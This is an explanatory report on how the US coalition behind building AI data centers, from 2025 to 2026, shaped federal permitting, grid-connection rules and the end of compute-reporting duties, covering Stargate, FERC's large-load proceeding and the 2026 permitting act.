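# The US coalition for building AI data centers and its effect on proposals to restrict computing power

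## Computing power, data centers and three ways to restrict them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. People measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications), in chips, or in megawatts of electricity the chips draw. Between January 2025 and December 2026, US federal policy shifted from monitoring the growth of compute and attaching conditions to it toward supporting that growth. AI companies, data-center developers, utilities, energy firms, investors and building unions pressed for this shift. Many of them relied on the national-asset argument, which claims that US compute is a source of national strength and that government should therefore help it expand. In the same period, the main federal requirement for companies to report large training runs ended.

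### Why frontier AI needs large sites

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each batch. Every adjustment takes computing operations. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how the total number of operations, or compute, came to look like the best single predictor of a model's performance. Researchers at Baidu and then at OpenAI found that performance improves in a regular way as developers scale up the model, the data and the compute. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how best to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. A company could therefore predict roughly how much a larger budget would improve a model before spending the money, which is a large part of why investors will pay for data centers.

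The H100, an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would take more than 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Developers therefore spread the work over tens of thousands of chips. Those chips have to exchange results constantly, which favors putting them in one place on a very fast network. Running a finished model for the public takes far fewer operations per answer, and a company can divide that work among several sites more easily, but with enough users the chips for it also fill large buildings.

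*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest tracked in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Chips account for less than half of a site's demand. Epoch AI calculates that a facility running Nvidia's GB200 systems needs 2.44 watts at peak for each watt the chips use, with the rest going to other server parts, network switches, cooling and electrical losses.

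### What a site depends on

The construction of AI data centers, and of the power plants and lines that serve them, is called the buildout. President Trump's July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), lists what it requires, including semiconductors, network switches, gas turbines, transformers, substations and transmission lines. A shortage of any one of these can delay a site that has all the others. The order also offers federal land, including space on military bases, and directs agencies to ease permitting.

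The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions on permits. NEPA may never apply to a private data center on private land. It applies when the project needs a federal permit, federal land or substantial federal money, and the review, or a lawsuit over it, can add years. Permitting reform means changing the law to shorten or narrow those reviews and lawsuits. Congress did that in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the 2026 permitting act, whose signing Geman (2026) reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*.

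Connecting to the grid is often harder. A utility is the company or public body that delivers electricity in an area, usually as a regulated monopoly. Its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its rates, can end up paying for a substation that one new customer needed. The 2026 permitting act requires data centers to pay for their own connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

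The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright urged it to take authority over grid connections for "large loads", meaning customers whose demand is big enough to need special arrangements. According to Latitude Media, the commissioners agreed unanimously that the existing rules lagged behind demand, but they declined to assert federal jurisdiction and told the regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules. The federal government can therefore influence these connections but does not fully control them.

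This physical bulk makes compute unusually easy to regulate. Officials can count chips and find a building that draws as much power as a town, but they can hardly measure what a developer intends or what a model's users will do with it. Gupta and Reddie warn against relying on how easy compute is to regulate. They point out that the Ukrainian military runs small, specialized models on modest hardware, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with US export limits, so a rule that covers only the largest computers will miss some dangerous systems. This is a serious objection to using compute to measure danger, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a government wanting to know who is training the largest models should start with the largest sites.

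### Reporting duties, licensing and caps

Take an imaginary company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and three imaginary laws it might face.

Under the first, anyone who starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations must notify the Commerce Department within 30 days. This is a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell the government about large data centers or large training runs. A company that reports its run can continue it.

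Under a licensing law, by contrast, nobody may begin such a run until the department approves it. The company has to supply whatever evidence the officials want and wait for their decision, and they may refuse the application. Even if they approve every application, licensing still delays each run and leaves them the power to refuse.

A cap is a legal limit on the compute used by one training run, one company or a whole country. If the law forbids any run above 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ must shrink it by a third or drop it, however good its safety precautions are.

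People often group these measures together as "compute regulation", but some are much more burdensome than others. A government can require reports without limiting anything, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI did (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of the largest models had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each contained. The reporting clauses gave officials no power to stop a training run or shrink a cluster.

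Reporting still burdens companies, and Gupta and Reddie note that large firms can absorb this kind of compliance while smaller laboratories often cannot. Reporting also produces a list of who runs what, which a licensing office would need, so a company with little objection to reporting itself might still object to the licensing that could follow.

The nearest real examples of licensing and caps come from trade policy. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most advanced chips through licensing, to slow China's military modernization. In January 2025 it went further with a "diffusion" framework that gave many countries quotas of compute, but within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would rescind them. Both measures applied to exports and did not limit what an American company could build at home.

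The June 2026 federal order on frontier models is milder than any of the three imaginary laws. It encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before public release, and it expressly prohibits a licensing or preclearance requirement. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to gain visibility without a formal approval process, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary. The order also applies to finished models, whereas a rule on compute would apply earlier, during training or even data center construction.

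Permits and moratoriums can look like restrictions on compute but are distinct from them. A data center, like a warehouse or a factory, may need an air permit or zoning approval, but the official who grants it judges emissions or land use and has no say over what the chips will train. A moratorium is a temporary ban on new data-center construction. New York imposed the first statewide one in July 2026 to protect the environment and the power grid, as ABC News reported in *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It lasts up to a year and covers sites drawing 50 megawatts or more, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *New York freezes new data centres for a year*. A moratorium slows the growth of compute in one place, but existing sites can still train models of any size.

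### From operations to megawatts

Rules about AI models tend to use operations, while rules about buildings use megawatts. The usual way to convert between them is through Nvidia's H100 chip. The H100 is no longer new, and it accounts for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But analysts still measure other chips in "H100 equivalents", a unit that Epoch AI defines by the H100's peak performance.

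Start with 100,000 of them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, their theoretical maximum is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations a second.

Real training runs fall well short of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% use the site completes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The electricity use is less certain. A common rule of thumb is 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, or 140 megawatts for 100,000 chips. A formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a similar figure. It multiplies the chip's rated 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other overhead, which comes to 1.45 kilowatts. The estimate for a real site is higher. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had the equivalent of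 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment alone could draw 139 megawatts. Cooling and losses would raise that by 20 to 40 percent, to between 167 and 195 megawatts. So 140 megawatts is a low figure for the whole building, though nothing below depends on the difference.

Those round numbers match the reporting thresholds in the 2023 order. Until the Commerce Department set others, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on any cluster in a single data center with a fast internal network and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The July 2025 order directs federal agencies to speed permits for AI data-center projects that add more than 100 megawatts of new load, which is roughly the size that owners once had to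 report. A project can also qualify in other ways, such as by committing $500 million in capital spending.

The conversion is approximate because the 2023 order did not fix a number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed above, so on a strict reading half as many chips might have reached the cluster threshold. The conversion also changes as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Over a year that means about 2.3 times the power and 3.3 times the compute, a gain of some 40 percent in compute per watt, which agrees with the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A fixed threshold in operations a second therefore covers smaller and smaller buildings, while one in megawatts allows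 more and more compute. By March 2026 New Carlisle had the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. If Anthropic used the whole site for one training run at 40 percent utilization, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations in a little over four days.

The two orders are compatible in principle, because a government can speed up a data center's permits and still ask its owner what is inside. Federal policy combined the two aims for six days in January 2025, when Biden's order to expand AI infrastructure and the reporting duty were both in force. The order's text on GovInfo cites economic competitiveness and the need to evaluate the risks of future frontier models.

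### Turning points, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 14, 2025: Biden signs the order on AI infrastructure.
- January 20, 2025: Trump, on his first day back in office, rescinds the 2023 order and its reporting duty.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the country quotas on compute.
- July 23, 2025: the White House publishes America's AI Action Plan, and Trump signs the order on data-center permits, which the American Public Power Association summarized for its member utilities.
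- June 2026: Trump signs the order on early access to frontier models, which rules out licensing.
- June 18, 2026: FERC directs six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for data centers, a step the Department of Energy (2026) applauded the same day.
- July 14, 2026: New York imposes the first statewide moratorium on large data centers.
- December 3, 2026: Trump signs the 2026 permitting act.

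This list doesn't show whether promoting compute made restricting it harder. The reporting duty ended six months before the July 2025 order offered large sites faster permits, which counts against the simplest explanation, that support for compute pushed out the restrictions. But the same people and arguments may have been behind both changes, or each new commitment to growth may have made the next proposed limit politically harder to support. Restrictions might also have failed in these years for reasons that had little to do with the buildout.

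## Who backs the buildout, what each wants and where they disagree

No single organization runs the campaign for the buildout. Most of its members do business with one another. An AI developer rents a data center, the landlord buys electricity from a utility, the utility buys gas or builds a power plant, and union electricians wire all of it. Each earns more when the others expand, so they all want construction to continue. But they make this money by charging one another, and since late 2025 they have been arguing before federal regulators about who should pay.

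### The members and their interests

AI developers want compute soon, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). Ten gigawatts is about twelve times San Diego's average power use. The chips in such a campus cost far more than the electricity they use, so a developer will usually accept a higher power price to open a year earlier.

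Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, own data centers and rent out the computing power. They want to build quickly too, but they are rich enough to finance power plants. A rule requiring every new data center to bring its own electricity supply would probably hurt them less than smaller competitors.

Firms such as QTS, Equinix and Digital Realty find land and power, build data centers and lease them. Their investors, including the private equity firm Blackstone, which owns QTS, commit money long before the rent arrives. A sudden ban could leave them holding land they cannot use. In an interview for *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026), energy lobbyist Matthew Leggett said investors need conditions that stay favorable "in a durable way". The Data Center Coalition is the industry's largest trade association, while NetChoice represents technology companies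 more broadly.

Utilities have a different reason to welcome data centers. State regulators set an investor-owned utility's rates to cover its costs plus a return on the money its shareholders have put into approved equipment. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations, half of it shareholders' money, and the regulator allows a 10 percent return on that half, the utility earns about $50 million in the first year and somewhat less each year as the equipment ages. Growth in demand gives the utility a reason to build more, which raises its profit. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., expects data centers to add up to about 30 gigawatts of demand between 2025 and 2030, according to *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report.

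The Edison Electric Institute represents the investor-owned utilities. Cooperatives and municipal utilities have no shareholders, so they gain less from building itself and worry more about being left with the cost. Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for them, told Cama that utilities want an orderly system for serving data centers while protecting their ratepayers.

Independent power producers own power plants but have no captive ratepayers. They sell at market prices or by contract, and they take the loss if a plant stands idle. They have mixed feelings about new construction because shortages raise the earnings of their existing plants. This also gives them little reason to support a utility that builds a competing plant with its ratepayers guaranteeing the cost.

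The fuel industries' interests mostly depend on which power plants get built. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026) welcomes faster grid studies as good news for drillers, pipelines and landowners, because most of the new plants proposed in the region would burn gas. Nuclear owners see data centers as customers that use power day and night, as reactors produce it. Wind, solar and battery companies also want the new demand, but they depend on fair access to the grid connection queue and object when a grid operator lets other plants go ahead of them.

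Building unions benefit from the construction jobs. Around 700 union tradespeople will work at a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, according to *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). They will be covered by a project labor agreement, a contract that fixes pay and conditions for the whole site. Those jobs end when the building is finished, so unions need a steady supply of new projects. A moratorium therefore threatens their members sooner than it threatens a company with data centers already running.

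### Lobbying and campaign money

More than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups reported lobbying the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same quarter of 2025. Cama, writing for E&E News, took the figures from POLITICO's review of disclosure filings. They count groups regardless of their position, so the increase is better evidence of higher stakes than of any one side's strength.

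Utilities were among the busiest lobbyists. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on lobbying in the quarter and Southern Company $3.2 million, the most in the energy sector. Companies do not break these sums down by issue, and some of the money went to subjects other than data centers. About three dozen organizations, including Meta, Google and the Edison Electric Institute, lobbied on a single bill about data centers and electricity rates. Cama judges that the lobbying has not stopped officials from acting but has helped prevent a national moratorium.

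The campaign money comes from a narrower group. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. By early September 2026 it had spent more than $28 million through its affiliates on congressional candidates who share its views on AI regulation, according to Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*. Its sister organization, Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, announced a campaign in August to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It told the news site Axios that it had $50 million. Moore links the group to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The group also planned a second super PAC, Building the Future, to back state as well as federal candidates.

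These sums date from two months before the November election, so Leading the Future's final total is almost certainly higher. The $50 million is money a group said it had, whereas the $28 million had already been spent.

Since 2024, the Data Center Coalition has set up local advocacy groups in eight states under the name America Connects, including Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. Their advertisements promise good jobs and respond to local opponents. Moore reports nearly 54 million YouTube views for the ads in five of the states. That figure gives some indication of the budget but doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

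### An offer to the states

In September 2026 part of the coalition tried a more conciliatory approach. OpenAI, Blackstone, QTS and SoftBank joined five building unions in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The unions represent electrical workers, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, ironworkers and insulators. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the alliance as a multimillion-dollar effort with plans that extend beyond the midterms. In its launch release, the alliance called itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026).

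The alliance proposes to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes that in return they will not impose moratoriums. It chose Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. The timing makes sense because in August the governor of Texas halted approvals and the governor of Pennsylvania tightened the rules, though both had courted data centers. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electrical workers' union, told Nichols that "blanket bans on necessary infrastructure projects would set back our economy".

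This is a concession, at least on paper, because the companies accept that states will regulate them. But the promises the alliance tested in its polling concern electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, so a state could get all of them without learning what the chips in a data center were being used to train.

### How a large load joins the grid

The coalition's sharpest disagreements begin after a company has found its land. A data center that needs several hundred megawatts cannot order service as a shop does. In the regions where FERC regulates the grid operator, the process runs roughly as follows, with many local variations:

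1. The developer asks the local utility for power. The utility, or sometimes the data center itself, then asks the grid operator for transmission service, the right to have power carried over the high-voltage lines.
2. The applicant pays a fee and shows that the project is serious, for example by proving that it controls the land.
3. Engineers model the grid with the new load added and identify the lines and transformers that it would overload.
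4. The parties settle who will pay for the extra equipment, known as network upgrades, and what happens if the project shrinks or disappears.
5. The utility builds the upgrades and connects the site, which must then follow operating rules. These may include curtailment, a temporary cut in its electricity use when the grid is under strain.

A new power plant goes through a separate study, which in many places takes longer than building the data center. That is why so many proposals involve studying the plant and the data center together.

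An imaginary example shows who pays in step four. A data center's owner asks for 500 megawatts, and the utility must spend $200 million on lines to supply it. Usually, the utility spreads the cost of the lines across all its customers and expects the data center's bills to cover a fair share. If the data center opens at 200 megawatts, or the owner builds in another state instead, the other customers must pay for the lines. A cost recovery agreement prevents this by making the owner promise a minimum payment even if the data center uses less power than planned. According to the law firm White & Case, the payment goes toward the transmission owner's revenue requirement, the yearly sum it may collect from its customers.

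Even a perfect agreement covers only the cost of upgrading the wires. If a large new customer arrives in a region short of power plants, electricity prices can rise for every household there, including those that pay nothing for the upgrade.

### Why the members disagree

Utilities worry about building for a customer who never comes, so they want deposits, minimum payments and proof that the project is real. Technology companies with the money to build worry about being delayed by speculators in the queue, and may accept all of these terms for a faster connection. A small developer that has not yet signed a tenant may be unable to meet them. The companies also disagree about whether money paid up front should be returned. If a data center pays for a line and then receives credits against its later bills, other customers may gradually take over the cost.

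Utilities and independent power producers fight over who supplies data centers. A data center can avoid a long wait through co-location, which means building beside a power plant and connecting on the plant's side of the meter. The producer gains a rich customer, but the utility may lose transmission revenue, and its other ratepayers may lose a plant that used to supply them. In November 2024, a divided FERC rejected changes to a grid agreement that would have let Talen Energy's 2,520-megawatt Susquehanna nuclear plant supply up to 480 megawatts to a co-located data center, according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*.

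The same rivalry appeared in the Midwest in October 2026. The grid operator MISO had proposed a faster study for large loads that come with their own generation. Clean energy groups and several states objected that the plan lacked protection for ratepayers and favored utilities that own both power plants and wires over independent producers, according to Howland (2026), in *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*. Such a utility can offer a data center both the plant and the connection, while an independent producer can sell only the plant.

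PJM tried to settle these questions by negotiation. Starting in August 2025, its members spent three months on rules for large loads and produced 12 rival proposals, including PJM's own. None won a supermajority in the advisory vote, so PJM's board had to write a plan itself. This is strong evidence that the coalition has no common position on the grid.

### The FERC proceeding since October 2025

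The proceeding began with Energy Secretary Wright's call for national rules on large loads, then generally defined as those above 20 megawatts. FERC's summary of the proceeding lists questions directly about these disputes, including whether data centers that agree to curtailment should get a study within 60 days, whether they should pay the full cost of upgrades, and whether they should be repaid over time. The answers filled more than 3,500 pages, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

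In June 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators to defend or rewrite its own tariff, the approved rulebook of prices and terms, rather than writing the national rule itself. According to Wilson and Li's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), FERC raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and asked for studies in 60 to 90 days, fees and financial commitments that grow as a project advances, cost recovery agreements, and new services for customers willing to use less power when the grid is strained. On the question of who pays, FERC largely sided with the utilities and their ratepayers. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes the aim as making large loads bear the risks and costs of the upgrades they need.

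Observers disagreed about how much power FERC had claimed. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, wrote that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted, which fits Latitude Media's account. Wilson and Li read the orders as FERC's clearest statement of its authority so far. These readings are closer than they sound. According to the National Law Review, Wright wanted authority over the connections themselves, but FERC claimed authority over the transmission service behind them, including the studies and upgrade costs, and left retail sales and local distribution to the states. Power for Tomorrow, an advocacy group, praised FERC for avoiding a single rule for such different markets.

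The orders apply only in the six regions, which account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, according to Wilson and Li. Georgia, South Carolina and most of Texas lie outside them, so FERC's new rules will do little in three of the American Infrastructure Alliance's seven target states, and state officials matter more there.

In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that arrived without matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM proposed an approach that relies more on choice on November 16. It would study power plants and large loads together in one year instead of two, and offer data centers new transmission services (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026).

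All six operators had filed proposals by November 19. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, a newsletter article for investors, gives the most detailed account:

- In PJM, customers on the faster services would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.
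- MISO would charge a $250,000 application fee that it never refunds, and would hold customers to the cost of their upgrades even if they never built the site.
- SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, would limit the upgrades that its whole region pays for to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less.

The two limits in SPP's formula are equal at 50 megawatts, the smallest size that counts as a large load. Above that size, the $25 million limit always applies, so if SPP uses the formula for each project separately, a 1,000-megawatt campus would get no more help from the region than a 50-megawatt site.

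The proposals await FERC's decision and would not help anyone who needs power next year. According to Marcellus Drilling News, PJM's new process would start in late 2027, and the first projects would finish it in 2029. Gayed says a large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

While FERC worked on binding rules, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House's request on March 4, 2026. They agreed to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades, without passing the costs to other customers, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-center developers and 23 governors, all Republicans, joined the pledge, NOTUS's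 *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* reports.

The signers don't have to keep the pledge, so it may not settle the argument about who pays. Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* points out that they took on no legal duty and face no apparent penalty. Some of them also gave up very little. In statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), the utility I&M said it was reaffirming what it already did, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric referred to a large-load tariff it had already proposed.

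The pledge was still useful to its signers. NetChoice's *Tech Signs the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* presents it as a simple message for towns deciding whether to accept a data center. The pledge also gave lawmakers a principle to put into law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously passed a similar bill in July, according to the Missoula Current, although Cama notes that it would only direct state regulators to consider making data centers pay for new generation. The 2026 permitting act later applied the principle to grid connections. Large technology companies had good reason to accept the principle because a higher power bill costs them less than a ban on building.

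### What unites them, and what does not

The members all expect growth, fear moratoriums and make a patriotic argument for building. At the July signing, Wright and Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said the pledge could help the United States win an AI race with China, and Leggett told Cama that companies generally support the push to win it. The argument suits the coalition because it supports building more of everything without settling who pays, who owns the power plants or what fuel they burn.

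Opposition to AI regulation is much less widely shared, at least in public. It is clearest in the group around Leading the Future. Build American AI applauded Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI, which, as Moore recounts, called for a federal framework that would override state protections, an approach known as preemption. The same donor network pays both to elect candidates who share its views on AI rules and to defend data centers. The utilities' lobbying that Cama describes concerns electricity rates, FERC and moratoriums, and the unions in the alliance talk about jobs and construction bans. Both may have private opinions about AI laws, but they have not made opposition to them part of their public case for the buildout.

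The coalition's members have aligned interests. A requirement to report large training runs would cost an electrician or a utility nothing. Licensing might delay the use of a finished site, which would worry its investors, but a landlord with a signed lease could still collect rent. A cap strict enough to reduce construction would hurt nearly everyone in the coalition.

Some proposals tie data-center construction to AI safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause all new data-center construction nationwide until AI safeguards are in place. A pipefitters' union with no view on how companies should test their models still has strong reason to oppose that bill, which puts it on the same side as investors who want fewer rules for the models themselves.

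## From Stargate to the permitting law of December 2026

The coalition's first win in Washington was a presidential announcement in January 2025, which cost the government almost nothing. An executive order followed in July 2025 and a statute in December 2026. The next president can revoke the order with a signature, but the statute will last until Congress changes it.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, Trump joined Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank at the White House to announce a new company, Stargate. It planned to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, with $100 billion to start immediately. SoftBank took charge of the finances and OpenAI of operations. Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, were the other founding investors.

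The $500 billion was a target, and the partners still had to raise most of it. Elon Musk said within hours that they didn't have the money, and Altman denied it. The developer Crusoe had started building the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, months before the announcement.

Stargate soon became OpenAI's name for a collection of separate deals. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI. In September the partners added sites in Shackelford and Milam counties, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Lordstown, Ohio; and a Midwestern location later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. A Michigan campus followed in October. By then OpenAI put the planned total at more than 8 gigawatts and $450 billion.

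Each site has its own financing. Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion for Abilene, and banks arranged some $38 billion in loans for the Shackelford County and Port Washington sites. The lenders rely on rent from Oracle, which relies on payments from OpenAI. Much of the program therefore depends on one young company's future revenue.

The first Abilene buildings were running by September 2025, and work on the $16 billion Michigan campus began in 2026. Bloomberg News reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a further expansion at Abilene, although the capacity already under contract there went ahead. Five months later OpenAI leased its 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, matching the capacity the partners had originally promised for all of Stargate. These figures mix running computers with signed leases and plans. The partners publish no combined accounts, so outsiders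 cannot tell how much of the $500 billion they have spent.

The federal government put no money into the venture. Trump publicized it and said he would use emergency declarations to help get its power plants built. The Abilene site needed little else from Washington because it is on private land, the Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's control, and a state agency handled the air permit for the site's gas turbines.

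State and local governments gave more. Abilene and the surrounding county waived 85 percent of the property tax on the new development. Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which it doesn't have to repay. Under this arrangement, the county holds formal title to the property, so the property is exempt from tax. The developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over 30 years instead.

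Congress also helped data centers, though not Stargate in particular. The tax law of July 2025 lets any company deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year the equipment is first used. The total deduction is unchanged, but it comes sooner, which is worth a lot to a business that replaces its chips every few years.

### The Action Plan and the order on permits

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. One of its three main parts, on infrastructure, recommends speeding up permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants, making federal land available for new sites, expanding the grid, and keeping existing power plants open. It also calls for training more electricians and other skilled workers, and for building secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies.

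The plan had no legal force. Trump signed three orders the same day, and one of them, Executive Order 14318, turned the permitting recommendations into instructions to agencies. The order covers data centers that pass the 100-megawatt or $500 million threshold and projects that supply them, such as gas turbines, transmission lines and chip factories. It also covers any project that protects national security or that the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy selects. That discretion lets the administration include almost any large project it wants.

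The order relies on two ways to avoid a full NEPA review. The first is the categorical exclusion, a finding that a type of action normally has no significant environmental effect and so needs no detailed study. Agencies had to list existing exclusions that could cover these projects and work on new ones. The second is a rule that agencies must presume federal support does not trigger NEPA if it covers less than half of a project's cost. A $2 billion power plant with a $900 million federal loan would fall under this presumption, because the loan covers 45 percent of the cost.

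The order also directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative offering loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. It opened suitable federal land to developers and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to help them reuse polluted industrial sites. It revoked Biden's January order on AI infrastructure, which had attached conditions to the use of federal land.

Agencies have carried out parts of it:

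- The Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.
- The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases for lease in October 2025.
- The Army Corps of Engineers confirmed in January 2026 that data centers can use its nationwide permit for commercial buildings, a standing approval for projects that do little damage to wetlands or streams.
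- The Environmental Protection Agency moved to let developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing before they have an air permit.

A developer who is offered land still needs a tenant, money and power. Most of the financing has come from elsewhere. In November 2025, for example, the Energy Department used a loan program much older than the order to lend Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

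More fundamentally, an executive order cannot change NEPA itself or control how judges apply it, and investors financing a 20-year power plant cannot count on the next president to keep the order in place. A statute could solve both problems.

### How Congress passed the permitting act

The leaders of the two Senate committees responsible for environmental and energy law introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on September 30, 2026. They were Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), written by supporters of the bill, describes it as the culmination of years of bipartisan effort.

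The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, voted for it, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted against it (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, and Trump signed it two days later (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*). The whole process took only 64 days.

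The bill moved quickly partly because Democrats were about to take control. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, reports that people expected any version to have less chance of passing the following year. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) complained that Congress had not held a single hearing on the November substitute, the rewritten text that the sponsors brought to the Senate floor. The law professor Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, considered the grid reforms long overdue but wanted the next Congress to decide, because the bill also curbed the courts.

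### What a lawsuit can still do

NEPA has never required an agency to choose the least harmful option. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the text of that November version, describes the review as a procedure that produces an "informational document" and states that nothing in NEPA requires a particular outcome. The review had force because a judge could cancel a project's permit if the agency had done the review badly, and the act removes most of that threat.

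Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review. The old limit was generally six years. NEPA had no deadline of its own, so the general limit on suits against the federal government applied, as Bookbinder's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) explains, citing the statute. Some projects already had shorter limits, including 150 days for many highways. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) gives the old limit as up to six years, while Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) incorrectly gives it as five.

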